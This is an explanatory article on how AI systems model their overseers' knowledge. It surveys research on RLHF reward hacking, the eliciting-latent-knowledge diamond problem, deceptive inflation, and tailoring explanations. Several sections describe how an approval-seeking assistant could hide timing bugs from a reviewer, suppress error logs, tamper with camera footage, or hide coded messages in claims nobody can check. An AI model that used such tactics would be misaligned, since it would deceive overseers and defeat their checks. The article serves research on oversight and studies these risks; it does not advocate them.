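# How AI systems model what their overseers already know, and why it matters

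## What it means to track an overseer's knowledge

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do much of their work for an overseer (also called an evaluator), the person or model that checks, grades or rewards their output. Overseers seldom know everything relevant to the work they check. An AI system that can work out what its overseer knows could use this to explain its work better, or to get bad work past the check. Researchers disagree about which to expect, and about whether current models track anyone's knowledge at all.

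A person's knowledge state is what she knows, what she wrongly believes and what she has no information about at a given moment. Suppose a reviewer checks code written by an AI assistant. She notices nine in ten failures of the project's tests but only one in ten timing bugs, which are faults that appear only when two parts of the program run in an unlucky order. These rates result from her knowledge state, but a different knowledge state could produce the same rates. She may miss timing bugs because she has never studied them, or because she wrongly believes that the tests cover them. To help her, the assistant would have to explain something different in each case.

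There is an information asymmetry between the reviewer and the assistant, meaning that one has relevant information the other lacks. The assistant may have seen signs of a timing bug while writing the code, but the reviewer sees only the result. The reviewer may also know something the assistant doesn't, such as that the program will run on forty machines at once.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne task

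Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and aims to others and to predict or influence them on that basis. People rely on it in ordinary conversation when they fit their words to what they believe their listeners know, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Deliberate deception also requires it, because a liar has to intend someone else to believe something false.

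The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, building on an earlier experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, and to give it the child has to set aside what he or she knows and answer from what Sally knows. Most children under four name the box.

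The code reviewer can easily end up in Sally's position. Suppose she reads a file and concludes that it works, and the assistant then makes a small change that introduces a timing bug the tests don't catch. The program is now faulty, but she still believes it works. An assistant that tracks her knowledge has to represent her belief separately from the actual state of the program.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a test-taker can give the right answer without attributing any belief to Sally, by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". This matters for AI because frontier models now match people on many such tests, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their performance as brittle when the format of a test changes slightly.

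### How approval becomes reward

What an overseer knows matters a great deal during training, when a model can learn to obtain her approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method, known as RLHF. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect people's judgments of its answers, typically by having them choose between two, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model stands in for people in almost all cases. In an early version of the method, the human had to review only about 0.1% of the system's behaviour (DeepMind, 2017).

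The reviewer's blind spot carries over into such a reward. Suppose she compares sound code with faulty code and picks at random whenever she notices nothing wrong. If the fault breaks a test, she notices it 90% of the time, so she prefers the sound version 95% of the time (the 90% plus half of the rest). If the fault is a timing bug, she prefers the sound version only 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for reward models, sets the difference between two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. The difference is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for the broken test and ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, for the timing bug. The assistant therefore gains nearly fifteen times as much reward by avoiding a failing test as by avoiding a timing bug, even if the two would do equal damage once the program is in use.

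Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this process but replaces the human rater with an AI judge. The practice began with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments have high noise and low bias, and AI judgments the reverse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reward inherits the AI judge's blind spots. In a pool of human raters, someone may know about timing bugs even if our reviewer does not. A single AI judge that misses them will probably keep missing them, so a model in training encounters the same gap repeatedly.

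Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how reward is given, without doing the intended task better. Wang and colleagues start from what they call the proxy gap, Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\* is the value of answer y to prompt x by the developers' real standard and r̃ is the reward that training gives it. Hacking occurs when training pushes a model towards answers that raise r̃ but lower r\*. Our assistant could do this by "repairing" a failing test with a change that introduces a timing bug, which would raise its score by about 2.7 and leave the program broken. Reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors, as in this case, is called judge hacking.

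OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early instance. A simulated robot was trained to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle even though the hand held nothing. It could learn this through trial, error and reward, without any concept of the evaluators' eyesight.

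OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which gave the evaluators the depth information they lacked. A tool that detects timing bugs could similarly help the code reviewer, but only if somebody has noticed that she misses them. Such gaps become harder to notice as AI systems take on work that none of their overseers fully understands. This difficulty has led to interest in scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the overseer cannot reliably check unaided. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a less able judge decides between them.

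### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

If the assistant tells the reviewer exactly what she needed to hear, or slips a bug past her, it might have reacted to cues in her wording, it might hold a representation of what she knows, or it might have used such a representation to plan what to say. It can be impossible to distinguish these explanations from a single exchange, and much of the argument about AI and theory of mind comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

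An AI system can react to an overseer's cues without having any model of the overseer. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) calls the human counterpart habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes it when he smiles, she may come to use the phrase more often without knowing why it works. An honest assistant that works by habit explains timing bugs when the reviewer's message contains a word like "deadlock", and simplifies when she writes that she is lost. This fails predictably, because people who write "deadlock" mostly know about timing already, while the reviewer, who never raises the subject, hears nothing about it. An approval-seeking assistant that works by habit has learned in training that passing tests and a confident summary win approval, so it produces those. Timing bugs remain in its code because training did almost nothing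 to remove them.

An assistant with the second ability has information about this particular reviewer, namely that she reads tests well but does not spot timing bugs. If asked whether she would notice the bug in line 40, an honest version answers that she probably would not. It may still send her the same summary it would send a specialist, because having information does not guarantee using it. *DialToM* (2026) draws a similar distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to respond to them sensibly. On the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), frontier models answered many questions about others' beliefs correctly but still failed to coordinate reliably. When the information does affect an assistant's answers, it amounts to a user model. An honest assistant with a user model adds a paragraph on timing for this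 reviewer by default, while an approval-seeking one predicts that the code will pass her review as it stands and stops looking for bugs.

Planning theory of mind goes further, to finding out what another agent knows and wants and choosing actions that change its beliefs as intended. According to Ho and colleagues, this takes a causal model of the other mind, because changing something that is merely correlated with a belief doesn't change the belief. In their example, Harold wrongly thinks that his favourite food truck is in the north lot. He uses the south door only when he believes the truck is in the south lot, so his choice of that door is an excellent predictor of where he will go. But urging him through it today would not change his belief, and he would walk out and turn north. Telling him to look out of the south window would correct his belief, because he can see the truck from there.

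With this ability, the honest assistant might ask the reviewer whether she has worked on programs of this type. It learns that she trusts tests and knows little about timing, so it writes a test that forces the order of events that triggers the bug. The test fails, and she now catches the bug nine times in ten instead of one time in ten. The approval-seeking assistant uses the same knowledge to hide faults from her. It replaces faults that the tests would catch with timing faults that they miss, truthfully reports that every test passes, and doesn't mention that two processes write to the same file at once.

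That report contains no lies. Moore and colleagues built a persuasion game around this kind of selective disclosure. A persuader knows all nine facts about three policy proposals, and the target lacks four of them. The target initially prefers one proposal and would prefer another if it knew all the facts, but the persuader wants the third. The target will choose that one if it learns only two particular missing facts, so the persuader fails by revealing everything or nothing. To succeed, the persuader has to know which facts the target lacks and what it cares about.

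In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) divide a related coding capability into parts and measure each separately: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the checker will accept it, and working out what the checker fails to test. They call the capability dual-use because a model can use it to satisfy both the checker and the task, or only the checker. Their checker is a set of automated tests with gaps in what it covers. It has no beliefs, so modelling it is simpler than modelling a person, who can learn, ask questions and become suspicious.

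Changing the overseer would help to separate the three abilities. The assistant could be told that a specialist in timing bugs will review its code from now on, with everything else kept the same, including the style of the messages. An assistant that only reacts to the reviewer's wording would carry on as before. One that represents the reviewer's knowledge without using it could report that the new reviewer will spot the bug, but would still leave the bug in. A planner would change its behaviour. If it is honest, it would drop the elementary explanation, and if it wants approval, it would fix the bug. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies similar logic to automated graders. It points out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. It calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that the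 model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and it tests for this by changing those beliefs. A change in behaviour would still not establish planning in the full sense, which includes finding out what the other party knows without being told.

### Where the views part

One view is that training will teach models to exploit whatever their overseers do not know. A model might even act as a "human simulator", reporting what a person with the available evidence would believe instead of what the model knows. A second view is that explanation and oversight depend on tracking a listener's knowledge, because an assistant cannot supply missing information unless it knows what is missing. A third view is that present models persuade people without modelling anyone's mind. Moore and colleagues defend this view for the model they tested.

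These views could be compatible, since a model could lack planning today and acquire it with more training, or use it honestly in one setting and not in another. But they give different answers to questions that experiments can test. Can models work out what a particular person knows when she has not told them? Do they represent their overseer internally, and does that representation change what they do? If a reviewer who misses timing bugs trains an assistant, does it just keep writing them, or does it also get better at convincing her that the code is sound? If a second AI system argues against the first in front of her, does she learn about the bug, or do both systems learn which arguments she cannot check?

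## The view that training rewards exploiting what the overseer does not know

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made a detailed early argument for this view in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published that December by the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. They use a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond to ask how people could get a model to tell them things it has worked out and they cannot see. They conclude that the obvious way of training a model to answer questions about these things could teach it to say what people would believe anyway.

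### The guarded diamond

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery, so they train an AI system to do it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage this second model rates highest.

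Such a search may find actions that let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it hangs in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look fine. But to predict it correctly, the predictor must contain information that the owners lack, namely that the picture would be there. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge.

The owners could try asking for it by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully when people can't be sure.

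Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the variables in the predictor that represent the diamond's location and translates them into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for a diamond. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. In every case that people label correctly, their conclusion is true, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. When the picture hangs in front of the camera, however, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

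Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label a thousand cases and get twenty wrong. A direct translator disagrees with the labels on those twenty, but a perfect human simulator matches all thousand because it reproduces the mistakes.

A human simulator has a good model of what its overseers know. It would learn this model without aiming to deceive anyone, because the labels record what people believe. The harm comes from the search for plans that look good, which would again favour tampering wherever tampering fools the simulated person.

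The owners could also try to collect labels that distinguish the two reporters. One owner might operate the vault, tamper with the camera and then record what really happened, which a colleague watching the footage would get wrong. A reporter that simulates the colleague would now lose points. But a reporter could instead simulate an ideally thorough person who checks the actions and the footage for every trick a human could think of. It would be right about the tricks that human operators devise, but wrong once the AI system finds one that depends on physics nobody understands. Other AI systems could teach the operators more physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this teaching would always keep up with what a predictor learns from data.

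### Why the human simulator may be easier to learn

If a direct translator and a human simulator score equally well, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. This may be the direct translator when the predictor is simple, because a human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason. But that model has a fixed size, whereas the translator has to become more complex as the predictor does. Translation is simple if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but more complex if it uses molecules, atoms or fields, and at some point imitating a person becomes simpler. A penalty on complicated reporters would then push training further toward the human simulator.

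A penalty on computation gives the direct translator a better chance, because it can reuse work that the predictor has already done. One version penalises the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it has to wait for. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a careful thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, the owners are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still steal it. A reporter that saves computation can stop there and answer that the diamond is safe.

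In early 2022 the center offered prizes for ways round these problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, at a total cost of $274,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples the center had listed so far. The judges then produced new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

The largest group of winners proposed giving the reporter's answers to another AI system and rewarding the reporter when its answers help that system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a picture has replaced it, so its answers ought to be less helpful. The counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its answers. The easiest code would use variations in wording, and some entrants found ways to remove those. A subtler code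 uses claims that the owners cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter can make up these claims to pass information to the other system while still telling the owners that the diamond is safe.

Sam Marks, another winner, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, there might be ten attempted thefts in which a screen goes up in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after. On the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames, so the footage shows nothing unusual. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, whereas a human simulator would report nine thefts and then abruptly report that the diamond is safe.

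To penalise such jumps, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural choice is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The Alignment Research Center offers a counterexample in which the predictor stores its conclusions as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so even a truthful reporter's answers would jump after a small change in the predictor's state.

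These counterexamples all concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible world in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. They do not argue that training usually produces human simulators, and they find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer the hard ones honestly. Christiano put the chance that some solution works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. The thought experiment gives a reason to doubt that good scores indicate honesty, but no estimate of how often they are misleading.

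### Rewarding the return that a human believes in

In the diamond example, honest and misleading reporters earn the same reward, at least while people label correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a setting in which misleading behaviour earns more. An AI system acts and produces a sequence of states s, whose true return G(s) is its total value to the human. She sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about how likely each possible sequence s′ is to have produced it. When she compares two logs, she tends to choose the one that leads her to expect a higher return, with odds that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

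Developers who apply ordinary RLHF proceed as if she had seen everything. Up to a constant, the reward they obtain is

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

G_obs is the average return over everything the overseer thinks may have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy (a way of behaving) π, and let J_obs(π) be its average G_obs. Given unlimited data, naive RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs, regardless of its J.

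Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J, so it gives up real value to correct a poor impression. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week to talk to an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and they never discuss what to do next.

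They prove that if naive RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and the best policy does not also maximise J_obs, the selected policy has at least one of these faults. For any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

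In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. Installing the drivers always works and is worth 1 point to the human. Installing CUDA works half the time, adding 10 points if it succeeds and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. The human dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

With ordinary logging, she gets 11 points half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5. The log shows her what happened, so the policy also looks worth 3.5. If the agent suppresses errors, the outcomes are 11 and −5, an average of 3. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, which would be worth 1, or to have hidden a failure, which would be worth −5. She then values the log at −2. Hiding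 errors therefore looks worth 4.5 on average (half of 11 plus half of −2), compared with 3.5 for ordinary logging, so naive RLHF selects it.

This is deceptive inflation. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the theory as a condition: a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error in its favour is at least as large as the true return it loses. Here the agent loses half a point of true return and gains one and a half points from the evaluator's error.

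The human would have to be very suspicious to prevent this. She values a visible failure at −4, and she would rate an ambiguous log higher than that unless she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks as if the agent had stopped after Python. The agent can request a long report that proves the installation succeeded, but reading it lowers the human's score by 1 point. The table gives the value of each policy relative to stopping after Python, assuming the installation has a 50% chance of success. "Trust" is the probability the human assigns to a successful installation when the log contains no message about NumPy.

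| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy, log errors only | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, full report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but the agent does not learn it with either a distrustful or a trusting overseer. If the overseer is distrustful, the agent learns to produce reports that she would prefer not to read. If she is trusting, it learns to do nothing and let her assume that it succeeded.

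These agents do not need to represent their overseer. Policies that happen to suit the overseer's beliefs receive more reward, so training makes them more common. The result supports the claim that training rewards exploiting the overseer's ignorance, but not the claim that models learn to track what an overseer knows.

This result also depends on the evaluator not learning from experience. Under the error-hiding policy, whenever a log shows only the drivers, the agent has hidden a failure. If she knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, she would mark such logs down accordingly, and J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because she would have to know exactly how the agent behaves. They used simulated evaluators in these small environments, but they also cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead people who had little time to check.

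### What it is worth to know the judge's beliefs

Even a perfect reasoner who knows how her evidence was produced can be persuaded if she must give a yes-or-no verdict. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. She and the prosecutor share a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and must then report the results truthfully.

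Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge's posterior probability of guilt for each of these 60 is exactly 0.5, and she convicts them all. She does this knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

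The best design depends on the prior. Suppose that only 10 defendants in 100 are guilty. The prosecutor should then let the investigation point to guilt for one in nine of the 90 innocent defendants, or 10 people. The judge's posterior is again 0.5, and she convicts 20% of defendants. If the prosecutor kept the investigation designed for a prior of 0.3, it would point to guilt for about 39 innocent people along with the 10 guilty ones. The judge's posterior would be only about 0.21, and she would convict nobody. The opposite mistake hurts the prosecutor less. With a prior of 0.3 and an investigation designed for 0.1, the judge convicts about 38%, which is less than the possible 60% but more than under full disclosure.

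In the model of Lang and colleagues, training does not reward misleading an overseer who knows the policy and reasons ideally, because her feedback rises in proportion to the return she expects. Her expectations are right on average, so the policy gains nothing by raising them in some cases and lowering them in others. A judge's verdict is different, because a posterior of 0.5 leads to the same conviction as a posterior of 0.99. The prosecutor can therefore leave the judge less certain about guilty defendants, still have them convicted, and get some innocent defendants convicted too. A code reviewer who either accepts or rejects a change is in a similar position to the judge.

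The example makes the strong assumptions that the judge applies Bayes' rule without error, has the same prior as the prosecutor and sees exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Few overseers know how an AI system selected the evidence in front of them, so the example's percentages do not apply to them. The prosecutor still needs to know the judge under at least one assumption that is more realistic. In a variant by Robertson, she gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict. The prosecutor can still gain, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate the difference.

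A persuader can learn something about a judge from her past verdicts. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants, but not what share are guilty. If the judge convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, then at least half of the 40 in every 100 she convicts must be guilty, and at most half of the 60 she acquits can be. The share who are guilty therefore lies between 20% and 70%. A model in training receives far more verdicts. It can settle on what works by trial and error if they all come from one unchanging judge, but if they come from many judges with different beliefs, it would do better to work out which kind of judge it is facing.

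Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train language models in a setting based on this theory. After training, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, was roughly as effective as far larger models at shifting another model's stated opinions, and the skill carried over to other listeners. But the persuader's prompt included the listener's prior and preferences. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can teach a model to use such information, though it did not test whether the model could find it out for itself.

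### Reading feedback through the human's beliefs

Developers could also use knowledge of an overseer's beliefs to interpret her feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Developers who know that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp can treat the approval as approval of grasping, and give the robot no credit for holding its hand in front of the camera.

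In their model, the human cares about certain features of behaviour and attaches a value R_ω to each feature ω. Let λ_ω(ξ) be the extent to which behaviour ξ really has that feature, and ε_ω(o) the extent to which she believes it is present when she observes o. The true return and her feedback are then

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) · R_ω  and  G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) · R_ω

The values R_ω are the same in both formulas. Developers who know her beliefs can work out the values from her feedback and then apply them to what really happened.

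Suppose the code reviewer always assumes that code that passes its tests has no timing bugs. She gives such code 10 points and failing code 0. The developers learn only that passing tests and sound timing are together worth 10 points to her. She might not care about timing at all. They then show her a program that passes its tests but in which a tool has flagged a timing bug. She gives it 4 points, so passing the tests is worth 4 and sound timing 6. From then on, they can give 4 points to any program that passes its tests but has a hidden timing bug, though she would have given it 10.

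The flagged program made this possible. Lang and Forré prove that developers can recover the true return if they can build the real features of every behaviour by scaling, adding and subtracting combinations of features that the human at some point believes she sees. They call a belief model "complete" if it leaves no ambiguity about the return. Without the flagged program, the reviewer would never believe that she was looking at code with working tests and bad timing, so no amount of feedback would reveal how she values such code.

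Lang and colleagues had run into this limit in earlier tests. They took four cases where naive RLHF failed and built the human's actual beliefs into the learning process. The agent then found the best policy in every case except the CUDA example with the numbers given above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the human's choices cannot show whether she values the two outcomes differently. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors fits all her feedback, and an agent trained on it keeps suppressing error messages.

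The method also assumes that developers can tell what the overseer believes about each observation and what each behaviour is really like. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind need someone to specify belief states by hand, which does not work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They prefer to train a monitor that reads the full record of what an agent did and reports deception, while a separate verifier checks the monitor's claims.

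Lang and Forré share the worry about hand-written beliefs, and accept that nobody can list all the features that a person has in mind. They show that a substitute belief model can stand in for the human's if it is complete and there is a linear translation from its features to hers that is compatible with her beliefs about what she observes. They propose building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts that people use. The translation only has to exist, which is a weaker requirement than in the diamond example, where developers would have to obtain the direct translator. They have not yet tested the proposal on a real model.

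## The view that good explanation depends on knowing what the listener knows

An AI system that can tell what its overseer has missed could also help her by pointing it out. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) argue that explanations work partly by filling specific gaps in the listener's knowledge.

Suppose the code reviewer has ten minutes to check a change that contains a timing bug. She already knows how the tests work, so she learns nothing if the assistant explains them. If it mentions "a race condition on an unguarded file handle", it gives her new information, but in words she doesn't understand. The assistant would help her more by writing that two parts of the program can save the same file at the same moment, that one will then erase the other's work, and that no test runs the two parts together. She doesn't have time to read a full account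 of the change and look up the terms, so she depends on the assistant to choose what she reads.

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative for a person if it introduces a concept that is new to her and connects it to something she already knows. Someone with high-school physics who asks why the sky is blue learns little from hearing that sunlight bounces off bits of air. An answer that used the term "solar zenith angle" without defining it would be new to her, but she couldn't connect it to anything she knows.

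Psychologists use the term common ground for the knowledge that a speaker and listener share and know they share. The speaker can leave this knowledge out but has to explain the rest. Speakers often misjudge what is shared because of the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something one knows. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and expected listeners to recognise about half of them. The listeners, who could not hear the tunes in the tappers' heads, recognised about one in forty.

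Training may give language models a similar fault. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *KNOWSIM* that RLHF encourages models to put everything into one comprehensive answer and teaches them little about what to explain first. In their example, a doctor and a patient both ask how to recognise that a slow-growing lymphoma has turned into an aggressive one. The doctor can use a dense answer about symptoms and imaging, but the patient lacks the concepts it relies on.

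### How an assistant can estimate what a listener knows

The simplest method is to tell the assistant who its audience is, for example by asking for an explanation "for domain experts". This describes a group, however, so it doesn't convey that the reviewer is an expert on tests but a beginner on timing.

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, instead estimate a person's expertise separately for each question, from her wording and typing. Their system records how long she holds each key, how long she pauses between keys and how often she deletes. A language model receives this record, the question and ten other questions from the same person, each labelled with the expertise she reported, and places her on a five-point scale from novice to expert. One participant who reported expert knowledge asked to be told everything about two scheduling methods. The model inferred from the wording alone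 that the participant was a novice who wanted an overview. When it also had the typing record, which showed that the participant had typed the technical terms fluently, it inferred an expert.

Across 1,270 questions from 40 participants, ExPerT's estimates were off by 0.398 points on average. The error was 0.488 with wording alone and 0.790 with typing alone, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method. But the earlier methods are a weak standard. Participants called themselves novices on 651 of the questions, so always answering "novice" would give an error of only about 0.95. ExPerT still does much better than that, but it predicts people's opinions of their own expertise. If the reviewer wrongly believes that she understands timing, a perfect prediction of her opinion would be wrong about what she knows.

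*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that explains software-generated plans for teams of robots and people. It tailors each explanation to a stated audience and to estimates of the user's attention and understanding. COMPASS cannot observe either directly, so it assigns probabilities to the possible levels of each. It then chooses the tone, format and amount of detail that the user is most likely to accept. In one scenario, an AI expert who usually gets detailed explanations gets short bullet points at the end of a long day. The system learns from which explanations users accept or reject, so it could come to favour explanations that people accept without understanding.

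What a person knows also changes during a conversation, and Lee and colleagues keep a running record of those changes. They divide a topic into roughly ten to thirty concepts and map which ones a person has to understand before she can learn others. The record places her at one of four levels for each concept: unaware of it, struggling with it, partly understanding it or knowing it well. After each exchange, a language model judges how well the assistant explained each concept, and fixed rules update the record. A good explanation moves her up one level, but she cannot get far with a concept if she lacks its prerequisites.

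Too much new material also slows her down. Each concept that comes up adds to a load L, by 1.75 if she was unaware of it and by only 0.35 if she knows it well. Her capacity τ is about 55% of the number of concepts in the topic. When L exceeds τ, the rules multiply her progress by

η = 1 / (1 + ((L − τ)/τ)²)

For a topic with 20 concepts, the overload threshold τ is 11. If an answer covers ten concepts that are new to the listener, her load L is 17.5, and she makes about 74% of the progress she would have made without the overload. If she already knows all ten well, L is 3.5, so she is not overloaded, but she learns nothing.

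This record belongs to a simulated user, played by a language model, that Lee and colleagues built to evaluate assistants, and the assistants do not see it. An assistant would have to infer a real person's record from her messages, and Lee and colleagues say that even her starting level is hard to estimate in open-ended conversation. In their tests with people, they gave some assistants the simpler task of reassessing the user's level at every turn and teaching novices one concept at a time. Assistants may also form estimates without being told to. Other researchers investigate this by training probes to predict a user's attributes from a model's internal activity.

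### Sounding right for an audience

Researchers have evaluated tailored explanations by asking whether they sound right for their audience, whether people rate them highly, and whether they improve understanding. An explanation can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could tailor explanations to a reader's education. They had it answer 400 "why" questions, each for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Three raters then guessed the intended level of each explanation. The majority guess was right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. For 40 questions, the researchers also picked suitable texts from the web for each level, and raters placed 79% of these correctly.

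Raters thought most of GPT-4's explanations suited high school students. GPT-4 wrote longer answers with less common words for more educated readers. But on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, its explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduates. A score of 54 usually indicates text for the last years of high school. These figures come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and may not hold for current models.

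Vázquez and colleagues ran a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations and judged whether each was for AI experts, domain experts or non-experts. They matched 49.8% to the intended profile in a construction case and 62.4% in a farming case, again compared with a third by chance. They recognised explanations for non-experts least often, at 36.7% and 23.3%. But the 72 explanations covered every combination of audience, tone, format and detail, so some explanations for non-experts were long and formal. The test therefore shows little about how well COMPASS's own choices would suit each audience.

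Writing for a particular audience may also affect accuracy. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, asked ten models to explain 2,194 concepts to the general public and to experts. AI judges gave DeepSeek-V3 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy when it wrote for the public and 3.41 when it wrote for experts. The judges compared the explanations with definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary, so they may have marked down some expert wording that was correct but different from the definitions. If the drop is real, an assistant that correctly identifies its reader as a specialist might answer less accurately.

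### Being rated well

People seem to prefer answers that take their expertise into account. In the ExPerT study, average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the model was given the level of expertise a participant had reported. Sixteen participants later compared three answers to each of their questions. On average, they rated answers based on an inferred level of expertise about as highly (3.98) as those based on the level they had reported (4.01), and both higher than answers written without any information about expertise (3.59). These ratings do not show whether participants learned more.

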